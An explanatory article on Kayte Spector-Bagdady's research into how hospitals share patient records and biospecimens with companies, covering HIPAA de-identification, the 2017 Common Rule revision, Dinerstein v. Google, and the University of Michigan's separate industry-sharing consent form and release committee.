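# Kayte Spector-Bagdady on hospitals sharing patient data and biospecimens with industry

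## What the law lets hospitals share, and why it became contested

Kayte Spector-Bagdady is a lawyer and a professor of bioethics in the University of Michigan's department of obstetrics and gynecology. She studies what an academic medical center (a hospital system joined to a university medical school) owes its patients when it gives companies access to patients' records and biospecimens, the blood, tissue and other material that hospitals take from people's bodies and keep. She is also the ethicist on the committee that reviews Michigan's proposals to share with industry. In *Health data sharing*, the university's health policy institute, IHPI, named her as one of three people integral to Michigan's approach, which asks research volunteers for a separate consent before companies get their material. She was first author of the May 2020 New England Journal of Medicine article that presented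 the approach.

Companies want hospital records because research on genes, drugs and predictive software works better with data from more people. In February 2020, Spector-Bagdady wrote in *Assessing genetic relationships between academia and industry* that hospital executives were reporting a flood of requests to sell or share health data. Some had already agreed. Major health systems had started selling the "mining rights" to their records and stored samples before the Covid-19 pandemic, the university's writer Kara Gavin wrote in *As Hospitals Walk Tightrope of Patient Data Sharing*. Two sets of federal rules usually allow this kind of commercial sharing without asking the patients.

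### How a record leaves the hospital without consent

The federal Privacy Rule was issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. It applies to health plans, to hospitals and other providers that handle standard transactions electronically, and to the contractors who process data for them. The rule limits what they may do with "protected health information," which is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. This includes a lab report with a patient's name on it, but not the average age of a health plan's members.

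A hospital can take a patient's record out of the Privacy Rule by removing the information that identifies the patient. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the hospital deletes eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more exact than a year, and most geography below the level of a state. (The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.) The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. In the second, a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a risk above zero, but the Privacy Rule places no restrictions on the de-identified data.

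The Common Rule, formally the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, dates from 1991 and governs research on people that federal agencies support. Researchers must obtain informed consent from their subjects, and a review board must approve the work, according to the overview in *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories*. But the rule generally covers only federally funded work, and it does not apply to de-identified data or specimens. Spector-Bagdady and her co-authors noted both limits in the opening of their 2020 article, which appears in The Living Library's *Sharing Health Data and Biospecimens with Industry*.

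Suppose a clinic draws a tube of blood to test a patient for anemia, and the laboratory keeps what is left over. Years later, a company asks for the leftover blood along with the patient's diagnoses and test results. Using them for a purpose other than the original one is called secondary use. The hospital strips the eighteen identifiers from the record and takes the patient's name off the tube. The record no longer counts as protected health information, so the Privacy Rule doesn't require authorization. The Common Rule doesn't require consent for the de-identified specimen either, and nobody has to tell the patient. Spector-Bagdady (2023) wrote in *Consent Does Not Scale* that this leaves only whatever policy the individual hospital, or even the individual doctor, has adopted.

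### The 2017 decision on biospecimens

Federal officials considered narrowing this gap in 2011, when they opened the first revision of the research regulations since 1991. According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, they acknowledged in their proposal that stored specimens and data were potentially identifiable, and called for people's general consent to future use. General consent is one broad permission, so researchers would not have had to ask again for each new study.

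Six years of public debate followed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* (2017), HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published the final rule on January 19, 2017. They left out any requirement of consent for research on de-identified specimens. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) states that the revision aimed to protect research subjects better while "reducing burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators".

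In passages that Spector-Bagdady quotes, the agencies acknowledged that a consent requirement appeared to match what most people wanted. They rejected it because it would "allow autonomy to trump beneficence and justice", meaning that giving every person a veto would deprive others of the benefits of research and distribute that loss unfairly. Hospitals would collect fewer specimens from fewer sources, and research on rare diseases would suffer.

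The argument has some merit. Asking for consent, recording the answer and honoring later withdrawals costs money for every specimen. Consent rates can also differ by race, ethnicity and income, so requiring consent may make a collection less representative of the population. Spector-Bagdady accepts the officials' conclusion for low-risk research but thinks it was applied too broadly. The officials were weighing research in general, but patients worry more about commercial use. Some commercial research also does not benefit the public, and the argument from public benefit is weaker when that benefit is in doubt.

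The 2017 revision contained one provision about commerce, which requires consent forms to state, when appropriate, that a company or anyone else may profit from a participant's biospecimens, even with identifiers removed, and whether the participant will share in the profit. This helps only people who are asked to sign a research consent form, and the patient with the leftover blood never is.

### Origin and use

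That difference between the research participant and the patient is close to the center of Spector-Bagdady's thinking. In *Best practices from the field*, her slides for a meeting of digital health specialists on February 20, 2020, she argued that the law governs health data and specimens according to how they were obtained. HIPAA covers identified material from clinical care. The Common Rule covers some identified material from research. For data that companies gather commercially, she listed the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare, and wrote "maybe" before all three.

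The people who supply the data, however, care about what happens to it afterwards. In one survey on her slides, cancer patients were asked about access to their de-identified medical information, with only the user changing between questions. Nine percent were uncomfortable with university research, 16 percent with drug companies and 48 percent with insurers.

Spector-Bagdady also argued that data with different origins end up in similar uses. A drug company looking for genetic targets may not much care whether a sequence came from a clinic, a federally funded study or a mail-order ancestry kit. Yet the people who provided those sequences had different protections, for reasons that have little to do with what they would object to. She concluded that neither regulation nor the market had resolved this mismatch between origin and use, and that other forces would have to, such as scientific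 journals' standards and hospitals' own policies.

Her scheme simplifies a little. The Common Rule's disclosure about profit and a HIPAA provision on the sale of records, which proved important in Chicago, both concern use. But they apply only to material that one of the two rules already covers, so they qualify her point more than they refute it.

### Dinerstein v. Google

The 2020 article cited recent controversies over hospitals sharing individual patients' data and specimens with companies. In her February 2020 post, Spector-Bagdady named two deals that had drawn attention, Google's arrangements with the hospital chain Ascension and with the University of Chicago. The Chicago deal led to litigation that made its terms public.

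In a December 2016 contract, the university agreed to send Google the electronic records of every adult who had used its inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between January 1, 2010 and June 30, 2016. The partners wanted to train software to predict medical events and reduce readmissions. The records included demographics, diagnoses, procedures, medications, laboratory values and vital signs. They also included dates of service and doctors' free-text notes, which the other hospital in the study, at the University of California, San Francisco, had not supplied. The contract forbade Google from identifying anyone.

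Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015, sued the university and Google on behalf of all the patients. He alleged that the notes still held identifying clues and that Google could identify him by matching the dates against location data from his phone, though he did not allege that Google had done so. He also relied on the hospital's privacy notice, which promised to get written permission before any sale of medical information. His admission form, however, allowed the hospital to share his information for approved research and said he would receive no compensation.

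This case differed from the tube of blood because the records included dates. Under the eighteen-identifier method, an admission date of June 4, 2015 has to be shortened to "2015". So unless an expert had properly certified the data, Google had received protected health information, even though people called it de-identified. HIPAA still permits such transfers for research in other ways. A hospital can release a "limited data set", which keeps dates but drops names and other direct identifiers, if the recipient signs an agreement with certain terms. It can also release records with a review board's approval. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the university had broken the conditions of either route.

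The university's defense was less successful on the sale provision. A hospital needs a patient's written authorization to sell protected information. Without it, a hospital sharing data for research may accept only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. Chicago had taken no cash, but it had received a perpetual license to use the trained models and their predictions for its own non-commercial research. The university argued that a sale requires a payment of money. Pallmeyer disagreed because the regulation refers to direct or indirect "remuneration" and elsewhere uses the narrower phrase "financial remuneration" to mean money. The license appeared to qualify as remuneration, so Dinerstein had plausibly alleged that the hospital sold his information without permission and broke its promise to him.

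He still lost, because the judge held that his contract claim, which he had brought because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, required economic damage. She rejected his argument that he had overpaid for care that came with a promise of privacy. She also rejected his claim to a royalty because he had shown no property right in the information. Courts in some states, including Vermont and Connecticut, let patients sue over a breach of medical confidentiality, but Illinois courts had not, and she declined to be the first in Illinois to allow it.

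In *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not shown a concrete injury, which anyone suing in federal court must do. Nobody had identified him, Google had promised not to try, and a breach of contract without further harm was not enough. He also could not rely on the university's gain from the license, because standing depends on the plaintiff's loss. Also, under Illinois law, the records belonged to the hospital.

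The appeals court ruled only on standing, so it never decided whether the license made the transfer a sale. Pallmeyer's reading remains one trial judge's view of a complaint, and a hospital lawyer could reasonably worry about it or discount it. The standing ruling has had more influence. In 2026 a federal court in Wisconsin relied on it in a privacy class action over Google's web-tracking software, as the law firm Duane Morris reported in *Wisconsin Federal Court Remands Privacy Class Action Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs' expert had testified that the software could link information to individuals, but the court wanted evidence that it had done so. HHS and state attorneys general can still enforce HIPAA, but a patient whose only complaint is that the hospital traded his records has little basis for a federal suit.

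### What hospitals receive

Hospitals make these deals partly for money, and industry helps pay for their biobanks, or stores of specimens. But payments in kind, such as Chicago's license, are increasingly common. Spector-Bagdady lists licenses to models that companies build with machine learning, discounts on the analysis of clinical data, and "awards" or invoice credits from the makers of electronic record systems. In 2018, for example, her own institution, Michigan Medicine, announced a $440,000 award from Epic, which makes such systems, for its contributions to health information technology.

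Researchers have their own reasons to work with companies, which may not show up in a hospital's accounts. They get data and publications, such as the paper Google and Chicago staff wrote together about their model. When Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues counted papers that used privately owned or generated human genetic data, they found 4 from 2011 and 57 from 2017. Almost all the papers with an academic author reused data that a company already held. The genetic testing firm 23andMe, which had more than 10 million customers at the time, did not charge academics for such access.

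More recently, the scarce resource has been computing power. In *The Genetic Data Market*, Spector-Bagdady (2025) notes that the University of Michigan reported access to 300 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 16,000 at a single site in Texas. Michigan has since joined an OpenAI program that offers universities research money and use of the company's computers.

Judging whether a hospital is selling its patients' data requires counting all of this, though most of it has no price. Under Pallmeyer's reading of HIPAA, exchanging data for a license can be a sale, just as exchanging it for cash can. The restriction applies only to records that still count as identifiable. If the University of Chicago had reduced the dates to years and removed enough identifying details from the notes to meet the de-identification standard, the sale provision would not have applied, and the university could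 have accepted the license or cash without asking patients.

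## Michigan's separate consent form and release committee

In 2018 Michigan Medicine began asking research volunteers for consent before sharing their data and biospecimens with companies, including de-identified material that federal law would usually have let it share without asking. Spector-Bagdady described this practice in "Sharing Health Data and Biospecimens with Industry," an opinion piece published in the New England Journal of Medicine's Perspective section in May 2020. Her co-authors were Raymond Hutchinson, a pediatrician and former associate dean for regulatory affairs; Erin O'Brien Kaleba, who directed the office that oversees clinical research data; and Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist and associate dean for research information technology.

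The authors called their approach "principlist" in the article's opening, which The Living Library reproduces. Bioethicists use the word for weighing a few broad principles against each other. The authors named beneficence and nonmaleficence (doing good and avoiding harm), respect for persons, and justice, and they also drew on evidence about what people who contribute data and specimens prefer.

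Federal officials had considered much the same principles in 2017 and decided not to require consent. Michigan let people refuse only the sharing of their data and specimens outside the university, so a refusal doesn't limit the university's own researchers.

According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), a set of case studies, Michigan's leaders consulted patients and research participants about the proposed policies. The people consulted trusted the university as a whole and supported broad sharing within it, with or without explicit consent. They were uncomfortable with companies, such as insurers or biotechnology firms, getting their data without express permission.

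### What volunteers sign

Volunteers for a Michigan study get the usual consent form and a second form about sharing outside the university. Those who sign the second form permit Michigan to share their samples and information with researchers around the world, including those who work for companies. The form states that researchers and their organizations may benefit from selling the data or discoveries, and adds: "You will not have rights to these discoveries or any proceeds from them."

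Volunteers must first discuss the form with research staff, who assess whether they understand it. In her February 2020 slides, Spector-Bagdady cited a 2016 review in which a conversation was the only intervention that consistently improved participants' comprehension. She complained that federal rules focus on the contents of consent forms, when the conversation matters more. Michigan also replaced long documents with a pamphlet for studies that use its biobank. "If you need 16 pages to explain it, you're not explaining it well," one of its leaders told the Academy.

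A signature on the consent form covers all industry uses that the university approves. If a company wants someone's samples for a project, Michigan tells the person which company and which project but doesn't ask for consent again, Gavin reported. The person can withdraw later, which stops further sharing.

People who decline can still join the study. Michigan marks their blood and tissue, from both research and ordinary care, and their health records as off-limits to industry. The university's own teams may continue to use all of these for academic research.

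One objection is that this permission is very broad. Spector-Bagdady's slides included a 2016 survey in which 68 percent of people agreed to blanket consent for a biobank, but 70 percent were unwilling once they heard a specific, controversial research scenario. Someone who signs Michigan's form can't know which companies will ask in ten years. Telling people about each project helps, provided they read the message and know they can withdraw.

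Matthew McCoy, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck that patients can hardly give informed consent to such secondary uses, and that many could not choose freely anyway because they have nowhere else to go for care. The first worry applies at Michigan as much as anywhere, but the second has less force there because patients can join the study without signing the extra form.

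Some researchers would give people finer control over their data. *Development of the authentication and authorization processes for the iAgree portal* describes software that lets patients control sharing across health systems, as an alternative to all-or-nothing consent. The software is based on the premise that some people would share more if they could choose which types of data to release and to whom. Nguyen, Morse and colleagues (2026) built a similar web prototype and studied how patients and health-system leaders viewed it. Michigan's form is simpler and lets people answer only yes or no to industry use.

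### Research participants and ordinary patients

Accounts differ on whether ordinary patients get this choice. The University of Michigan Medical School's written policy, *U-M Medical School Procedures Governing Human Data & Biospecimen Transfers to Industry* (2018), covers data and specimens from both patients and research participants, so the release committee has a wide remit. The extra consent form seems to apply more narrowly. Gavin described it as something research participants sign. In her slides, Spector-Bagdady described the committee's scope as material "collected during research" and listed clinical data and specimens for future consideration.

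The National Academy of Medicine reported in 2022 that Michigan had extended its opt-in consent from the biobank to the broader population of patients. Later evidence suggests instead that these patients could not refuse. For *Lessons for a learning health system* (2023), Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues showed focus groups of Michigan patients an excerpt from an updated clinical consent form that disclosed research use of their data and specimens. One participant called it "absolutely wrong, that you cannot opt out of this." The same year, Spector-Bagdady wrote in her comment on consent that Michigan was refining a way to notify patients, and she defended notifying them even if they could not refuse.

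People who join research probably get the separate choice, while other patients get notice. (The Academy may have meant that Michigan now recruits for its biobank from all its patients.) If only research participants get the choice, a patient whose leftover blood a company wants would probably never see the extra form at Michigan either. The committee would still have to review the request, but it is unclear what consent it would look for, since that patient never signed a research form. A volunteer who joins a study and refuses to share her data with industry may therefore have better protection for her medical record than a patient who was never asked.

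### How the release committee works

The release committee reviews any transfer of individual-level data or specimens to a company, a non-academic foundation or a professional society, even when the material is de-identified. Three kinds of sharing are exempt:

- summaries and counts that disclose nothing about any individual;
- material from industry-sponsored trials, where participants have already agreed to share information with the sponsor;
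- transfers to government agencies and other academic institutions.

Despite the last exemption, Michigan requires the extra consent if an academic partner uses a commercial platform, such as a disease registry that a company supports. Otherwise a company could get the data through another university.

A researcher who wants to share existing material sends the data office a project overview, a list of the data or specimens, a draft budget and any draft contract. The researcher must also supply every version of the consent form used while the material was being collected. For new projects, the data office gets involved earlier. Its staff ask whether summary figures would be enough, or whether the company could run its analysis on Michigan's computers without taking the data away. They also look for conflicts of interest and advise on the wording of the consent form.

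The committee then recommends approval or refusal to the dean of the medical school, who makes the final decision. It can attach conditions, and researchers can revise and resubmit a refused proposal. The university's contract offices negotiate with the company only after approval.

The medical school's preferred contract leaves ownership with the university. The company may not try to identify anyone and must contact Michigan if it comes across identifiers. It may not resell or pass on the material, and it needs written approval for any secondary use. It must return or destroy everything when the project or contract ends, and the terms still apply if someone buys the company. These terms partly make up for the limits of withdrawing consent, which stops only further sharing.

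Michigan also expects payment. According to the University of Michigan Medical School's *Data & Biospecimen Sharing*, each project's budget must include the cost of preparing the material, a transfer fee of at least $5,000 and, where applicable, the material's fair market value. The school may accept services or returned data instead of money. Under the 2018 policy, half of the first $300,000 of market value goes to a discretionary account of the lead researcher or research program, and the department and the medical school get a quarter each. Of any amount above $300,000, the school gets half, and the discretionary account and the department get a quarter each.

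The policy directs this money to research, but researchers still have a reason to propose transfers. That may be why the policy leaves both the valuation and the weighing of risks to the medical school, although the school also gains from approvals. The university's published list of committee members, which may be out of date, includes the head of technology transfer, lawyers, research administrators, the director of the review board's office and Spector-Bagdady, but no patient representative. Michigan's leaders told the Academy that they hoped to add patients to the committee.

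### A hypothetical request for tumor samples

In a hypothetical case, a company developing a cancer drug asks a Michigan oncologist for 500 stored tumor samples and the matching treatment records. She collected 300 of the samples before 2018, using consent forms that allowed broad research use but did not mention companies. Staff asked the volunteers who gave the other 200 samples about outside sharing, and 120 agreed.

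The company could get a count of all 500 tumors by type and stage without going to the committee. If it needs the tissue, the 120 samples with the extra consent can go forward. The 80 from people who declined are off-limits. So are the 300 older ones, because Michigan does not exempt samples collected before the new rules. The oncologist can try to contact those 300 people. If she reaches 150 of them and 100 agree, the company gets 220 samples. Federal rules would usually have let the company have all 500 once they were de-identified.

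Real consent forms can be harder to classify. Spector-Bagdady's slides quoted one from a Michigan cancer-sequencing study. It said that the university and "collaborators including commercial entities" could profit by filing a patent, and that researchers elsewhere could use the information. Committee members could reasonably disagree about whether that was explicit enough to cover sending a participant's tumor sample to a company.

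If the cancer is so rare that the 300 older samples are most of those in existence, the committee may make an exception after weighing the search for a treatment against each person's right to consent. Michigan may ask the donors again where it is feasible to reach them, according to the National Academy of Medicine. *A New Approach to Sharing Patient Data and Maintaining Privacy*, a trade report in Inside Precision Medicine, describes exceptions when researchers can no longer contact people, and mentions rare diseases and emergencies such as Covid-19.

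Gavin's account supports the exception with research showing that people who enroll in studies accept some risk to help others with their condition. Sharing their data carries no physical risk, only a small chance of re-identification. This is a decent argument about risk, but it doesn't answer the many people who dislike commercial use because they object to a company's profit or purposes. The stronger case for the exception is that there may be no other source of samples for a rare disease.

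### What Michigan's numbers can support

Inside Precision Medicine reported that Michigan had used the system with about 80,000 patients and volunteers by 2020. Between 50 and 75 percent of research participants gave the extra consent, depending on the project. The rest did not, even though they had already volunteered for research and talked with staff. Some may have been undecided rather than opposed. Still, this is good evidence that the choice matters, since a hospital that relied on de-identification alone could have shared those people's material anyway. Patients who never volunteer for research might well agree less often.

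Refusals can also leave companies with less representative samples, and Michigan's leaders told the Academy they wanted to reduce racial and ethnic bias in recruitment and consent. The overall consent rate doesn't show how large the problem is.

The committee rarely rejects a proposal. It meets every two weeks and considers about three new proposals each time, nearly all of them for research partnerships rather than outright sales. It had rejected six of about 70 projects by 2020, and 15 of more than 250 by the time of the Academy's case study. The early rejections mostly concerned samples from before the new consent process, whose donors the researchers could not easily reach. The Academy also cites unacceptable contract terms as a reason. It dates the committee to 2019, but the policy of July 2018 had already given the committee its duties.

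A rejection rate of about 6 percent could mean that the committee is lenient, or that the data office, as part of its job, fixes or discourages bad proposals before they reach the committee. Knowing how many proposals researchers withdrew, and how often the committee changed the terms of a deal, would help distinguish these explanations.

All these figures come from people who run the system. Spector-Bagdady, Hutchinson and Kheterpal sat on the committee, and Kaleba's office staffed it. Kheterpal also had research grants from Apple, Merck and the device maker Becton Dickinson, alongside public and charitable funding. The published policy largely confirms their description of the procedures, but these ties are a reason for caution about their judgment that the approach is an ethical way to speed up discovery. The figures include no comparison with a hospital that relies on notice or de-identification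 alone. They also don't show whether volunteers understood the form better, or trusted the university more, than they would have under another system.

### Other hospitals

The National Academy of Medicine's case study brought the approach national attention but did not test it independently. The report was meant to describe "exemplar groups" that share data successfully, according to IHPI, and its account of Michigan was based on interviews with Spector-Bagdady, Kheterpal and the cardiologist Brahmajee Nallamothu. According to the case study, more than 20 full-time employees staffed Michigan's data-sharing activities, of which the committee was only one, and a smaller hospital might struggle to match that staffing.

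Within months of the Michigan article, Cole, Sengupta and colleagues published a different set of rules in *Ten principles for data sharing and commercialization*, drawing on discussions among hospitals, universities, software vendors and regulators. They agreed with Michigan on sharing the minimum necessary, banning re-identification and resale, and setting up a review committee, and they recommended that the committee include patients. They wanted permission to use data to be revocable at any time, and they barred companies from combining it with other data sets without explicit permission.

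Michigan's policy and the ten principles from Cole and colleagues differ most on consent and money. Michigan asks for patients' permission on a separate consent form. Cole and colleagues would tell patients the purpose of data sharing but not require their permission, and they argued that patients cannot completely control how a medical center uses information it created. They were stricter than Michigan about money, writing that a hospital could recover its costs and charge for expertise but should not "merely sell data for profit." Michigan's policy lets the university seek market value for the material itself.

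Washington University in St. Louis and its partner BJC HealthCare adopted a policy in January 2022 that is much like Michigan's. Its principle on recovering value, as set out in Payne's *Human Data Review Committee* (2023), matches Michigan's almost word for word, including the phrase "defraying historical acquisition costs." The instructions for what happens after a refusal are also very similar. The resemblance suggests borrowing, although neither university's document mentions the other.

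If Washington University did borrow from Michigan, it left out the separate consent form. Its committee checks that a planned transfer is consistent with any consent form that researchers used to collect the data, but the policy does not require new permission from people. The School of Medicine also seeks fair market value, and it exempts research that its own staff take part in or oversee. Partnerships of that kind make up most of the Michigan committee's work. Philip Payne, who leads the Washington University committee, co-wrote the ten principles. In the same presentation he introduced CuriMeta, a venture to supply patient data and research services to drug and device makers, and listed among its attractions "no per-patient cap to provider economic upside." That is hard to reconcile with the principle that financial gain should not be a primary driver, though Cole and colleagues had said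 they were not speaking for their institutions.

Many hospitals seem to have less in place than either university. For *Ethical Dimensions of Clinical Data Sharing by U.S. Health Care Organizations*, Jackson, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed 24 informatics leaders from 22 organizations. Most organizations had no specific policy for sharing clinical data externally, even with companies, and Kaplan told Kusterbeck that several of the people responsible for data sharing did not know whether their organization had one. Approval processes varied widely, and organizations most commonly relied on HIPAA de-identification to protect privacy. The organizations told the public little and gave individual patients little control.

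Jackson said many interviewees' hospitals also lacked good technical means of letting patients opt out. Michigan needs such means to keep its promise, because staff can honor a refusal only if the patient's record and samples are visibly marked. One interviewee reported that a review board examined every outside request, so Michigan is not alone in reviewing such deals. The study had 24 respondents, too few to estimate national rates. But if even informatics leaders don't know their hospital's rules, patients are unlikely to learn them.

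NIH's *Hospitals Sharing Patient Data and Biospecimens with Commercial Entities* describes a broader project led by Spector-Bagdady, which was due to run from August 2022 to May 2026 and had $466,507 in its first year. She planned to study hospitals' policies and dealings with companies, and to measure which kinds of hospitals had been approached by companies and which had shared data. She also planned to ask which practices patients would accept, and whether their answers differed by race and ethnicity. The results from hospitals do not appear to be public yet.

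## What patients expect to be told

Spector-Bagdady has surveyed and interviewed people about what hospitals owe patients who never volunteer for a study and so never see a form like Michigan's. She concluded that hospitals should tell these patients about commercial sharing, even when they can't refuse it.

### Surveys about companies and profit

In 2018 Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues published an online survey in *Health Affairs*. They gave a nationally representative sample of 886 adults a scenario about a biobank and commercialization, then asked them questions. According to the University of Michigan's *Selling access to human specimens*, only one in four would be comfortable with companies getting access to their leftover specimens from a university or hospital, and two-thirds would want to know about it. Spector-Bagdady reported in her slides that 77 percent were uncomfortable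 with university hospitals using specimens to generate income.

Sixty-two percent of respondents said profits should support only future research. Jodyn Platt, the survey's senior author, said that hearing about commercial interests made people less likely to participate, but that a promise to reinvest the money in research encouraged them again. The team recommended that biobanks disclose how they will use the money, which goes further than the Common Rule's disclosure about profit. However, the respondents were reacting to a scenario and were not being asked to donate tissue.

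In a second survey, published in JAMA in 2022, the team studied which kinds of sharing people most wanted to be told about. The National Opinion Research Center surveyed 2,054 adults from its standing national panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the country. Respondents first watched a video about a fictitious patient and learned the rules on who could use her data and samples, according to Gavin's *Whether it’s medical records, blood or tissue, patients want to know*. They then rated, on a four-point scale, how much they would want to be notified in eight situations. The situations varied by whether the material was health information or a biospecimen, whether it identified the person, and whether a university or a company would use it.

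A majority of respondents said it was "very true" that they wanted notice when their biospecimens were used commercially, with or without identifiers. Borfitz (2022) reported in *Public More Protective Of Their Health Information Than Their Biospecimens* that only about 40 percent wanted notice when a university used de-identified records or specimens. Respondents most wanted notice when companies used identifiable health information.

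The video made the respondents better informed than most patients would be, but they could ask for notice without having to weigh it against slower or more expensive research.

The survey also found that people wanted notice about their records more than about their specimens. In 2015 federal officials had proposed stricter rules for specimens than for de-identified records, but they dropped the idea in 2017. Spector-Bagdady calls this stricter treatment of specimens "biospecimen exceptionalism" and thinks it makes little sense, because a vial of blood reveals nothing until someone tests it. She told Borfitz that critics of exceptionalism had no citation to support them before the JAMA survey. That is slightly overstated, because in an earlier poll of patients, *A survey of patient perspectives on the research use of health information*, about 46 percent said they would need to know the exact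 research purpose before consenting to the use of identifiable records, compared with 30 percent for specimens.

Patients are more comfortable with some commercial uses of their data than others. *Patient consent preferences on sharing personal health information during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed two groups of patients at UHN, a hospital network in Toronto. In one group, 35 percent were comfortable sharing with for-profit companies when the hospital was not directly involved in the work, but 53 percent were comfortable if medical research at the hospital later led to a commercial product. The other group was less comfortable with both, at 32 and 37 percent. A hospital that told patients only that "researchers" may use their data would leave out a distinction that matters to some of them.

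### Why she prefers notice to consent

Spector-Bagdady had urged hospitals since 2020 to tell patients more than the law requires, to show them respect and avoid distrust. Her 2023 comment, "Consent Does Not Scale," explains why she would not have hospitals ask their permission as well. The title comes from the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who were writing about digital consent.

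Her case is partly practical. A consent rule would require emergency room staff to explain the future research use of a blood sample to someone with symptoms of a heart attack. She told Borfitz that this would cost money and distract patients from the risks of their upcoming procedure. Hospitals would also lose specimens from patients who were unconscious or too ill to decide.

She also worries that some groups would be underrepresented. In December 2021 she and her colleagues reported in Health Affairs that Black, Asian and Hispanic patients were almost twice as likely as White patients to decline to join a University of Michigan databank. If a hospital invited 1,000 White patients and 1,000 Black patients, and 20 percent of the White patients and 38 percent of the Black patients declined, it would have 800 White participants and 620 Black participants. Findings from the collection might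 then apply less well to Black patients.

But the same study found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to be eligible for recruitment. Michigan's eligibility rules therefore caused some of the imbalance, and a hospital could change such rules without taking away patients' choice about taking part. Dropping consent would make the collection more representative partly by using material from people who would have refused, and in Michigan's data those people were disproportionately from minority groups.

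Her other objection is that consent often fails to inform people. For *My Research Is Their Business, but I'm Not Their Business* (2020), Spector-Bagdady, Krenz and colleagues interviewed patients in a head and neck cancer research program, and the patients' own oncology providers, about their views on the commercialization of cancer data. A related paper from these interviews, *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Enrollment in Precision Oncology Research*, reported that both patients and providers had difficulty understanding the science. All the patients had already agreed to take part in the research. Interviews like these can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a signed consent form is weak evidence of understanding, even when the patient has a specialist to ask.

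Spector-Bagdady thinks the apparent conflict between these two objections, that consent forms teach people nothing and that asking for consent changes who agrees, comes from how researchers run their studies. When a researcher explains at length in an interview that a company may buy the specimen, the participant learns this and becomes less willing to agree, at least hypothetically. In a clinic, a patient gets a form in which one sentence among many mentions companies, and reading it changes neither what the patient knows nor what the patient decides.

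This is a plausible reading of separate studies, not a finding from one experiment that compared the two settings. Michigan's experience fits it, since many volunteers there don't agree to commercial use after talking with staff. A hospital can use a quick form that almost everyone signs without understanding, or have a real conversation after which many people refuse. Michigan could add the conversation for research volunteers with fairly little extra work because staff were already talking to them about a study. Patients having a routine blood test have no such meeting, which probably explains how Spector-Bagdady can defend consent for volunteers and only notice for other patients.

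She bases her argument for notice on her two objections to the 2017 decision, that patients care more about commercial use and that not all of it serves the public. She thinks hospitals should therefore tell patients about sharing with companies, even where the public interest outweighs a patient's claim to consent. She calls notice an "obvious compromise" because it is unlikely to reduce the number of specimens.

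### The duty to contribute

Faden, Kass, Goodman and colleagues gave the strongest support for leaving out consent in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013). A learning health system keeps studying its own care to improve it. Patients in such a system get better treatment because doctors learned from earlier patients. Faden and colleagues argue that patients can have a moral obligation to take part in low-risk research in return. Spector-Bagdady agrees in some cases. She told Borfitz that "it really shouldn't be a democracy" when the risk is extremely low and the benefit to the community is great.

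In a 2023 survey of Michigan patients by Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 72 percent agreed that patients should share their health information for low-risk research, and almost 98 percent agreed that hospitals should tell patients how the hospitals use that information. In focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on the Learning Health System*, Kelley, James and colleagues found that patients saw research on medical practices as separate from their usual care. The patients expected to be told about it and, in most cases, asked for their individual consent. A hospital that relies on an argument about what patients ought to do should expect some of its patients to disagree, although their disagreement doesn't refute the argument.

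The duty is also harder to establish when a company is involved. A patient who benefits from a hospital's past research may owe the hospital something in return, but it's less obvious that she owes her tumor sample to a drug maker that will charge her full price for the resulting drug. Spector-Bagdady notes that Faden and colleagues, like the federal officials, were not discussing commercialization.

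In *Selling Clinical Biospecimens*, Schwartz and Hartsock consider a harder case than Spector-Bagdady's, in which hospitals sell patients' specimens to private companies without consent, for unspecified purposes that may not even be research. They contrast this with the health system Geisinger's partnership with the drug company Regeneron, which got broad permission to use patients' specimens and genetic sequences to make money. More than 4,500 of those patients received results that could affect their care, while someone whose leftover blood a hospital sells usually gets nothing comparable. Like Spector-Bagdady, Schwartz and Hartsock think that telling patients shows them respect even if they can't opt out.

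But her two premises seem to justify more than notice. If a company's project has little public benefit, little outweighs patients' wish to refuse, and telling them about the project doesn't change this. The reasoning that rules out using their data or specimens without telling them also seems to rule out, for at least some commercial uses, doing so without letting them refuse. The best reply is that a committee like Michigan's could reject projects without enough public value, and notice would be enough for the rest. But the compromise would then depend on how strict the committee is, which patients would have to take on trust.

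### Telling Michigan's patients

Spector-Bagdady and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of notifying patients in *Lessons for a learning health system*, first published online in September 2024. For a 2023 survey, they recruited 480 Michigan patients through the university's website for research volunteers and randomly assigned each to see either a poster or a mock newspaper article. Both said that Michigan Medicine used patients' information and specimens for research and protected their privacy. Respondents answered the same questions before and after seeing it.

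Trust fell slightly, with the average answer moving from 1.66 to 1.74 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement with "I trust Michigan Medicine." People also became a little less comfortable and more concerned about privacy, although they thought the hospital was more transparent. All these changes were statistically significant, but they were smaller than the team's threshold for a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). The researchers concluded that the results gave no policy-relevant support to the fear that openness would harm patient care or the hospital's reputation.

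The experiment is reassuring about notice of research in general, but it provides little evidence about the notice that Spector-Bagdady thinks hospitals owe. Neither the poster nor the article mentioned companies, and commercial use worried people most in the earlier surveys. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw neither the poster nor the article, which would have shown whether answers shift simply because people answer the same questions twice.

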